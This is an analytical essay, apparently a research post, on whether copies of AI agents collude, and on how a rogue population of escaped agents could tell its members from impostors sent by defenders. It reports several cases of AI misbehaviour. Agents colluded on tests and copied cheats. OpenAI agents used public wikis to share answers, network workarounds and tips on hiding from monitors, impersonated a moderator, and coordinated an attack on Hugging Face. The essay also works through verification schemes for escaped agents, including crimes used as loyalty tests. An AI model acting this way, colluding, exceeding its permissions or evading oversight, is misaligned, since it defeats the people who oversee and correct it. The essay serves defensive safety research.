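One of Vaid's findings is consistent with some influence of shared weights. Agents copied cheats written by an agent in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Agents may have been more easily persuaded by code in their own style, but the experimenters' cheats may also have been cruder, and Vaid didn't test cheats written by a different model. Telling agents that the code was their own didn't make them copy it more often. All 84 copied a cheat when Vaid presented it as a teammate's, but only 72 did when Vaid presented the same code as their own earlier attempt.

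### Shared weights or shared circumstances

On this evidence, incentives, channels and example explain collusion much better than shared weights do. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping two copies' memory could cut their collusion from 100% to zero, while replacing one of them with a different model changed little. The coding experiment shows that copies can also fight. Conflicting orders or a shortage of computing power would be enough to set parts of a rogue population against each other.

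Cahyono's agents, however, didn't know whether their partner was a copy, so the comparison could reveal favouritism only if they recognized a copy's writing, which most models do poorly. Some models cooperate more in simple games when told that their partner reasons as they do. A better experiment would pair agents with copies and with different models on the same checking task, and separately vary what each agent is told about its partner. It would be evidence of favouritism if agents colluded more whenever they *believed* their partner was a copy. If only real copies colluded more, their similar habits would be the more likely cause.

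Shared habits probably matter most when agents can't communicate. Copies are better than different models at guessing each other's choices, so they should find it easier to settle on a price or a meeting place without talking. When different models can chat, they can agree on one directly, as the auction sellers apparently did.

Shared weights also affect whether a whole population colludes, even without loyalty between its members, because copies tend to behave alike. In a mixed group, some models may refuse to take part, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when GPT-4.1 kept inviting it into secret alliances. If every member had been a copy of GPT-4.1, none would have refused. But in a population of Claude Opus 5.5 copies, the cheat that spread through Vaid's networks would probably not have spread beyond the agent that planted it.

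## Agents that met on a public wiki in 2026

In most of the collusion experiments, researchers chose the agents' partners and gave them a communication channel. In May 2026, agents looking up statistics on the web began using a channel they had found themselves. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described it on September 4 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEwiki. This 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

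Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, about US statistics. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question and then waited 43 minutes without knowing what would come next. Later questions had time limits of only seconds. An agent further ahead in the same series already knew the next questions, so its notes were valuable to those behind it. The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it. They posted answers anyway and gained an advantage their developers hadn't intended, which is what Von Arx and colleagues mean by collusion.

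In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) adds the first clean-up and the size of the June surge to their timeline.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| May 24 | Agents first post on DSEwiki, starting with lists of useful links |
| June 2 | A moderator removes the posts |
| June 16 | Agents start messaging each other directly and make about 13,000 edits in a week |
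| June 19 | An agent notices that somebody is deleting pages and makes a backup |
| June 21 | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| June 22 | The edits abruptly stop |
| June 26 | Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki |
| July 1–2 | Agents make a few last edits |

### Whose agents they were

Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an analysis by the technology consultancy noze, adds that 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits on DSEwiki came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. But anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username or rent a server from Azure. The timing is better evidence of OpenAI's involvement, because the edits stopped the day after the first visit from an address linked to the company. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened.

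On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). CTech quotes the company as saying that "our misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that it promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour within weeks.

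Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Its spokesperson also told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that attack.

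Volunteers have since looked for more boards. By September 10, they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). They could read the posts but in most cases couldn't tell which company was running the agents. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### How separate agents reached the same page

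Willison calls it an open question how the agents found this wiki. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* suggests that each agent searched for sites it could write to, and that DSEwiki came up early. noze similarly describes the wiki as a focal point for agents with the same training and problem.

The investigators' search gives this explanation some support. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of software an agent in this position might use, and then asked it for examples. The second wiki program it named was the one that runs DSEwiki and similar sites. If a model from another company makes nearly the same suggestion, the agents could have ended up on these sites without sharing weights. They also didn't all choose the same site. Reuters lists others, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and a hobbyist site about text-editing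 software. DSEwiki may have become the busiest partly because agents that arrived later found it already in use.

Willison also raises the possibility that, if the agents were still in training, those that used the wiki scored better, and training then made later versions more likely to go there. In that case, an agent's arrival at the page would be evidence of its training history, though a defender's copy of the trained model could find it too. Willison hoped that OpenAI would say whether this had happened. Von Arx and colleagues couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

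Agents on the wiki could use page titles to find others with the same questions, much as the copies in Tan and colleagues' wiki experiment found one another's notes. One page was called "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", after a statistics website and the subject of the questions.

### Names, requests and trust

The agents posted under more than 3,700 names they chose themselves. noze quotes three of them: "OpenAIResearchMar23Smoking", "OpenAIResearchApr23" and "SectorAgentFeb16OAI". Each includes a reference to OpenAI and what looks like a date, and two include a subject. None indicates which model the agent ran on. An agent reading these names would have learned that the author claimed to come from the same company, but not that it was a copy.

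The agents' requests suggest that they cared more about the task than about which model the other agents were. One post addressed any agent working on the same questions about an industry, listed the US states that had come up so far, and continued, "If you are ahead on the same sequence, please append later states here." It also asked agents with a different sequence to say so. Another post asked for help from any "cohort" that was ahead. The agents that wrote these posts assumed that other agents existed and sorted them by which questions they had received. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* gives no sign that they also sorted them by model. Only three posts used the word "swarm" for the group, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

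Agents also acted quickly on strangers' advice. On June 20, one posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. The second agent tested the advice by trying it, but this didn't show that the poster was trustworthy, because a defender could also have posted working advice to gain the agents' trust.

Von Arx and colleagues sort the agents' behaviour on the wiki under eight headings, none of which covers agents asking one another for proof of identity or suspecting a false post. Some agents did correct honest mistakes, which is a different problem from detecting planted ones. For example, "OpenAIResearchApr23" published a correction to its own measurement of how long its working environment lasted.

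The lack of visible suspicion is weak evidence that the agents trusted everyone. The investigators could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their private reasoning, so they would have missed an agent that distrusted an answer and ignored it. The agents also risked little by trusting a stranger, since a false answer might lose them one question, and with seconds to reply they had no time for a careful check.

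Some of the help took up the helper's limited time. "SectorAgentFeb16OAI" warned others that their session would probably end once they answered the fifth question, so they should post it on the wiki first and then answer within 13 seconds. An agent that followed this advice used part of its 13 seconds on a post that could help only others. It may have done so out of generosity, in imitation of earlier posts, or from a habit learned in training, and the posts alone aren't enough to tell which.

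### Deleted pages and a false moderator

On June 19, an agent noticed that somebody was deleting the wiki's pages in alphabetical order. It made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ", so that the page would be among the last deleted, and posted a notice to tell other agents where to find it.

The notice was public, so whoever was deleting the pages could also read it and follow its directions. The agent had found a way to keep the notes available for longer, but outsiders could still read them. This is a little surprising, because Fortune reports that agents also used the wiki to share tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors. An agent worried about infiltration would have had reason to move the notes somewhere only members could find, but anyone could find the ZZZ page.

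Agents also posed as one of the site's moderators. According to CPO Magazine, they copied the moderator's username but replaced an ordinary "e" with a different character. The investigators don't know why the agents did this.

The false username suggests that at least one agent understood that people on a wiki judge others by their names, and that a name is easy to fake. The same trick would work against agents, since anyone could have signed a post "OpenAIResearch" followed by a date. It isn't known whether any agent realized this. The moderators deleted the posts, and there is no report that they posted false answers under such a name, so the incident didn't test whether the agents would have noticed the deception.

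### The Hugging Face agents

Another group of OpenAI agents built a message board in July and used it to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident to internal cybersecurity work, and Von Arx and colleagues also believe this was a separate group. The record of how its members treated one another is much better than for the wiki group, because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. However, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts.

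The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and about 1,200 agents eventually took part. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most were copies of one another working alongside a few agents with different weights. Wijk and colleagues don't describe either group treating the other as outsiders.

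When these agents called each other "exact duplicates", they meant that they had the same task. The newcomer that introduced itself this way on July 9 had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. In its recorded reasoning, the founder decided to share its notes immediately after noting the newcomer's claim. The newcomer then became one of the board's main organizers. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments traceable to it. If it had been an impostor, it would have been directing much of the group within a day or so.

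The founder had one good reason to trust a newcomer, though. The board was inside a system that OpenAI ran for its own agents, and outsiders would have had trouble posting there, so being able to post was rough evidence that a newcomer was one of those agents. DSEwiki was public, so posting there was not evidence of this.

Agents began to doubt one another's identities on July 13, after one admitted that it had confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. A different agent thought the post might have been malicious, reasoning, "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone." Agents then began to publish cryptographic keys under their names and sign important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, compared with about 63,000 readable messages on the board since July 7.

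Nothing linked an agent's first key to a genuine member, so an impostor could also have published one. Some agents verified signatures, but at least one saw that a message appeared to be signed, ran the script it referred to without checking the signature, and reported that it had acted on signed authority.

The transcripts also suggest why the agents cooperated. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score their work, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't check the labels closely. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, because some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained these agents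 to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That habit may have carried over to strangers on the board.

### Cooperation without recognition

Unlike in most of the laboratory studies, nobody set up either board to test whether agents would collude. noze describes the wiki task as one for a single agent, with no mention of other agents, though this description relies on the agents' posts because neither noze nor Von Arx and colleagues had the full instructions. The agents still found unfamiliar agents, worked out a way to sort themselves by task, and kept cooperating for weeks on real websites. This makes it harder to dismiss the collusion seen in experiments as a product of an artificial game, although these agents were also doing exercises that OpenAI had set.

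Neither incident is evidence that agents recognize copies by their writing. The wiki agents had a meeting place and a shared task, and many announced that they came from OpenAI. An agent that couldn't recognize its own prose could have joined in just as easily, and a correct answer from another company's model would have been equally useful to it.

The wiki posts also can't show how reliably agents found each other, because they leave out agents that looked for a board and failed, or found one and left without posting. Suppose 3,700 agents posted under one name each. That would be about 93% of the agents if 4,000 had the task, but less than 1% if 400,000 did. The number that had the task isn't public. OpenAI has the agents' reasoning, which could show how many searched for a board and whether any doubted what they read there.

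The July board is the more useful precedent for how an escaped agent might decide whether to tell a stranger where its backups are. Its members shared freely for more than four days and began signing messages only after a case of mistaken identity caused trouble. Agents with more to lose might start checking identities sooner. The agents on the wiki had little reason to check, and those on the July board already knew how to sign messages before they saw a need to.

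## Could a rogue population tell its members from impostors?

On the July board, being able to post was rough evidence that an agent belonged there. Escaped agents on scattered servers would have no such filter. If a stranger asked one of them where it kept its backups, the agent would need another way to tell whether the stranger was a member or an impostor. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that puts an impostor into a group of escaped agents, so any answer has to be inferred from experiments that test the relevant abilities separately.

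A defender could send three kinds of impostor:

- An imitator is a person or a different model that writes in the style of the population's model.
- A same-weights impostor runs on the population's own weights but follows a defender's instructions.
- A turned member used to belong to the population, until a defender captured it and changed its instructions, edited its memory or retrained it.

An impostor with the same weights as the members may be easy to obtain, since a defender could download any of the models that replicated in the tests by Air and colleagues. Making an existing member work for the defender would require control of the machine it ran on, but perhaps little else. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent's personality, instructions and long-term memory in text files. Anyone who controlled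 the machine could rewrite those files.

The argument that a population would easily recognize its members has four premises:

1. Members can spot their own model's text in ordinary messages.
2. Outsiders can't produce such text.
3. Agents with the same weights have the same goals.
4. Agents act on what they recognize.

If all four were true, a population could safely admit strangers after reading a few paragraphs from each.

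### Spotting the model in an ordinary message

A classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text can do so very accurately under good conditions. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

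Much of the evidence was in the choice of words. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". The classifier was still 88.9% accurate after the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words in each response. An agent that had saved enough labelled messages could train a similar classifier, even if its own model could not recognize its own output.

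The best current models can do part of this job without training. The ten models that Bai and colleagues tested in 2025 were barely better than chance at naming a text's author, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues got very different results in *Frontier models need only one text* (December 2026). They had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then tested five models, each of which read one text at a time and named its author, with no list of candidates and no web access.

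| Model reading the text | Right company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, for texts from eight others | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The top three reader models could clearly recognize writing from their own company's models. This is much stronger evidence for the first premise than any result from the older self-recognition tests, although the readers were naming a company rather than identifying text as their own.

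A model that can tell which company's model wrote a text may still fail to recognize a copy of itself. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models from 2026. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by the 2026 models. Both usually named an older model from the same company. A population running on a new Claude model could therefore exclude an impostor that wrote like Gemini, but would have trouble excluding one that ran on last year's Claude.

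Populations that run on open-weight models would be worse at telling members from impostors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight reader in the test, mostly named OpenAI or Anthropic regardless of who had written the text. Open-weight models are also the easiest for an escaped agent to install, so the agents most likely to spread may be among the worst at recognizing each other.

Trained classifiers also struggle to tell closely related models apart. Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, found in about 3 million texts from 12 models that most confusion was between similar models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sun and colleagues' accuracy fell to 59.8% when the candidates were four sizes of the same Qwen model, where guessing would score 25%. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, got 81%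 with eight models from different families, but only 66% when telling Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would score 50%. If the errors fell equally on both models, 66% accuracy would give a likelihood ratio of about 2.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of message. On prompts that Modarres and colleagues kept out of training, it was 95% for arguments and advice, but 36% for rewrites of a given text and 39% for texts that combined several sources. The latter two tasks fix most of the content in advance, which leaves less room for a model's own habits. A short request for the location of a backup would probably leave even less, so a rogue agent might identify the sender more reliably by asking for an essay.

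These classifiers also have to choose from a fixed list of models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. A population's classifier could similarly misidentify an impostor whose model was not in its training data, and it could mistake the impostor for a member if the nearest match was the population's own model.

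### Finding someone else's words in one's own text

A defender might alter a member's notes instead of messaging it as a stranger. *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes the closest experiment to this. One model wrote a story, and another model, or sometimes the same one, changed part of it. The first model then had to find the changed part. The study used six frontier models and 36,000 stories.

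The models did better than chance on average, but accuracy varied greatly between pairs. One model might easily find another's changes while the other failed to find its changes. Changes were harder to find in longer stories and near the beginning or end of a story.

An agent checking its own records would have a harder task than the models in the experiment, which only had to locate a change. The agent would first have to suspect that there was one. Its notes might run to hundreds of pages and include passages from websites and other agents, so text in a style unlike its own would be normal. A careful defender could also make the edits with the model the agent runs on.

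### Whether outsiders can produce the style

A human impostor who wrote their own messages would probably be caught if one of the best current models checked them. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of texts that AI had written in full and mistook only one of 9,687 human texts for AI writing. The impostor could get around such a check by having a model write the messages.

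Even if a model writes an impostor's text, the content might reveal the human behind it. When a human had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a human 99.3% of the time. The model had only lightly edited some of those texts, which must have made the task easier. Still, a defender would be safer letting the model choose the ideas as well as the wording.

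One model can learn another's style from examples. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on responses by Llama and another on responses by Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two Qwen variants apart with 98.9% accuracy, so each had taken on features of its training data. When they trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. A defender with enough intercepted messages could probably train an imitator in the same way.

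Some models may already pass for Claude without anyone intending it. The three strongest readers in Desai and colleagues' test attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. They noticed the same dry wit in these texts as in Claude's. The researchers connect this with Anthropic's reports that the companies behind these models had trained on Claude's output, a practice called distillation. If a population of Claude agents met a Kimi K3 agent, the verdict "this is Claude" would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.89, or about 1.1.

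A classifier given samples from both models can do better. Modarres and colleagues distinguished distilled models from their teachers with 75%, 78% and 99.6% accuracy in three pairs. But a population would need labelled samples of the impostor's writing, which an impostor wouldn't provide. Distilled models also still resemble their teachers. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built a system that compares how probable a text would be under each candidate source, and it identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tested.

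Members may also disguise their own writing style to avoid human detectors. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) measured how much this would reduce the performance of a classifier that had to choose between seven models.

| Change to the text | Accuracy (chance 14%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 98.7% |
| Translation into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% |
| Rewriting in a different style | 29.0% |

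Sun and colleagues' classifier was still 91.4% accurate after paraphrasing, but they had trained it on paraphrased texts. A population that knew how its members disguised their writing could do the same, and this would help until the members changed their method. Modarres and colleagues' results suggest that it would not restore all the lost accuracy. Their accuracy fell from 81% to 56% after a full paraphrase and the removal of formatting and punctuation.

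An impostor with the same weights as the members needs no disguise or training. Sun and colleagues tried to tell apart responses that one Llama model had produced with different sampling settings, which control how it picks each word from its own probabilities. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, where guessing would score 50%. The same weights can be much easier to tell apart when they use a different persona, as Llama did when it wrote as a pirate, but a defender would presumably give the impostor the members' normal persona.

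### How much repeated tests help

Since a single check is weak, a cautious population might require several. In an example with invented numbers, a test has a hit rate of 0.87 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and one message in 100 comes from a member. The likelihood ratio is 0.87 / 0.10 = 8.7, and the odds of membership start at 1 to 99. The table tracks 10,000 messages through three tests whose errors are independent.

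| Tests passed | Members remaining | Outsiders remaining | Probability that a sender is a member |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 87 | 990 | 8% |
| Two | 76 | 99 | 43% |
| Three | 66 | 10 | 87% |

The agent can be fairly confident that a candidate who passes three tests is a member. But only 0.87³, or 66%, of members pass all three, so the population turns away 34 of its 100 members. That is a serious loss for a group that depends on finding its scattered members.

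The assumption that the two tests are independent is also generous. If 80% of the outsiders who pass the first test also pass the second, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.87 / 0.80, or about 1.1, and confidence rises from 8% to 9% instead of to 43%.

Impostors with the same weights as the members limit how confident the population can be that a sender is a member. Suppose 100 of the 9,900 outsiders are same-weights impostors in the members' usual persona. The tests can't distinguish them from members, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Three tests leave 66 members, 66 same-weights impostors and about 10 other outsiders, so a sender who has passed all three has about a 47% chance of being a member. More tests of the same kind would remove the remaining other outsiders but could never raise that probability above 50%. If the defender sent 300 same-weights impostors instead of 100, the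 maximum would be 25%.

### Same weights, different side

An impostor with the same weights as the members is a counterexample to the premise that shared weights mean shared goals. The premise is weak even without impostors, since copies with conflicting instructions sabotaged each other in Anthropic's coding experiment.

The premise may still be partly true. If a model went rogue because of its training rather than its instructions, other instances might share that tendency. Any copy, including one working for a defender, might then be somewhat sympathetic to the rogue population. That would be as much a problem for the defender as an advantage for the population, but none of the experiments on copies has tested it.

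The last premise, that agents act on what they recognize, has mixed support. Several models cooperated more in simple games when researchers told them that their partner was similar to them. But models overestimate how similar others are to them, and the agents on the public wiki used answers from strangers without visibly checking who wrote them. A group of agents that trusts strangers, whether human or AI, is easier to infiltrate, even if its members are good at recognizing each other.

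Shapira and colleagues found related weaknesses in February 2026, when 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to trick agents that ran on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own machines. Some obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some could be fooled by false identities. The researchers warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. But they had ignored OpenClaw's security advice, and an agent that expected to be hunted would probably be warier.

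### Keys, shared history and costly actions

A population that understood the limits of identifying members by style could ask for other kinds of proof. A member could sign its messages with a cryptographic key, mention something only an earlier contact would know, or do something a defender would be unwilling to do.

A valid signature proves only that the sender has the key. *SAGA* (2025), a proposed security system for lawful AI agents, deals with several ways another party could get it. An attacker who takes over an agent also takes over its identity and can contact the agents it knows. An agent that replicates passes its keys to its replica. An agent can also give its keys to another agent, which then has the same powers. The system limits the damage with access tokens that expire after a set time or number of requests, and allows only human users to register new agents.

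A rogue population could copy the expiring tokens, but it would need a substitute for the registration. Existing members could vouch for new ones, but this would be slow and would not help two members that had never shared a contact. The population could also keep a central list of members, but that list would be the first thing a defender looked for. These are inferences, since *SAGA* was designed for agents with owners.

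An agent might test a stranger by asking what the two of them had discussed on a certain day. A correct answer would show that the stranger had been in that conversation or had access to a record of it. An impostor with the same weights but no record would have to guess. The security questions that Davidson and colleagues studied wouldn't expose this impostor, because they draw on a model's general tendencies, which the impostor shares. But a member that had changed sides could still answer correctly from its own memory files. The test would also reject a true member that had restarted without its files.

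A defender could also try to fabricate a history for an impostor. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* considers it plausible that advanced models could distinguish real internet conversations from synthetic ones. This ability would help a rogue population that required its members to show long records, but a defender who had seized a server would have real records to show.

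Actions that impostors would be reluctant to take are proof of an agent's past conduct. Requiring them is the only one of these checks that depends on what an agent is willing to do, so it can work against an impostor with the same weights. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 80% of members would carry out a certain crime on request and only 5% of impostors would. Carrying it out would then have a likelihood ratio of 16 in favor of membership. The action must be one that defenders can't fake and can't or won't carry out. A gift of computing time, for instance, would prove little because a government could easily pay for it.

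Such tests would burden the population too. Each crime risks exposing the member that commits it, and the tester has to confirm that the crime took place. Members also differ in what they are willing to do, so a population in which most agents only wanted income might lose many of them by demanding an attack on a hospital.

| Check | What passing it proves | Imitator | Same-weights impostor | Turned member |
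|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Resemblance to the model | Sometimes passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| Signature | Possession of a key | Needs a stolen key | Needs a stolen key | Passes |
| Shared history | Past contact, or a record of it | Needs stolen records | Needs stolen records | Passes |
| Costly action | Past conduct | Passes if the defender allows it | Passes if the defender allows it | Passes if it acted before capture |

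No check in the table proves that a member is still loyal. A member can have the right weights, the right key and a long shared history, and can have committed several crimes, but a defender can still capture it later. A population could catch agents that had changed sides by repeating the checks that require a sacrifice, but each repeat would require another sacrifice.

### What limits the defender

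The defender's advantage depends on having the weights. If the escaped agents ran on an unreleased model, its developer would have to take part in the defense or share the weights. The population could also fine-tune itself after escaping, so that its weights no longer matched the defender's. Modarres and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to two small models at several strengths. Stronger fine-tuning made the result easier for a classifier to tell from the original model, but for Llama the classifier could hardly tell one strength from the next. An impostor with the original weights might therefore stand out eventually, while one with a slightly outdated variant might not.

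Defenders may also be unwilling to cause harm. A police force or company that let its impostor attack a hospital to win trust would cause the kind of harm it was trying to prevent. A population that knew this could test its members by asking them to carry out such attacks. Legal authority might permit some lesser offences, but none of the published proposals seems to settle which ones.

The model playing the impostor might also be unreliable. Its safety training might make it refuse to deceive other agents or pose as a criminal, or it might share whatever tendency made the population go rogue and warn the others. A defender would therefore need to monitor its impostors closely, which could give them away, for example by delaying their replies.

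Deception could also damage trust that humans may need later. *Being honest with AIs* argues that developers can deceive AI systems in some tests without ruining their own credibility if a clear policy forbids deception in negotiations. An infiltrator that made promises to win confidence would blur the distinction between tests and negotiations. Rogue agents that had met such impostors would have less reason to believe a genuine offer, such as better treatment in return for surrender.

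### Proposals to deceive or divide rogue agents

Published proposals come close to describing this kind of infiltration. Gruetzemacher lists deploying "countermeasure AI" among the mildest responses to an AI that is resisting human control, along with closer monitoring and targeted isolation. Research on ordinary agent networks treats infiltration as a threat. The survey *Security of Internet of Agents* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious robot poses as a cooperative teammate while secretly recording how the others move. A defender could presumably use the same method.

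Other proposals don't require defenders to pass a membership test. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* calls for decoy systems at several levels of difficulty, some of which would attract only agents with advanced abilities. A rogue agent that breaks into a decoy reveals itself to the defender even if it never trusts a stranger. However, defenders would learn less about the population's plans from decoys unless the agents discussed those plans there.

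Pappa and Williams, in *The Agentic AI Army That Never Was*, suggest that a fictional swarm of AI defenders might influence an attacker more than a real one. They would even encourage the attacker, human or AI, to discover that it was being deceived. If the same holds for a rogue population, a credible rumour of impostors could create much of the suspicion that real impostors would.

Writers disagree about whether such suspicion would split a population. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against the hope that humans could stay in control by playing misaligned AIs off against each other. It mentions two standard reasons why AIs might cooperate without loyalty. They may reason that similar minds will make the same choices, and they may come to trust each other by inspecting each other's code. A commenter on the essay objects that this assumes systems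 with abundant computing power, and that in practice engineers would pass only sparse records between them.

The commenter's remedy suits AIs that humans still run, since nobody controls what escaped agents send one another. Inspection is also harder for escaped agents than the essay suggests. An agent would have to show a stranger its instructions and memory, including where its backups are, before it knew whether the stranger was an impostor. The stranger could show false instructions in return, unless the agent could verify what was running on a machine it didn't control.
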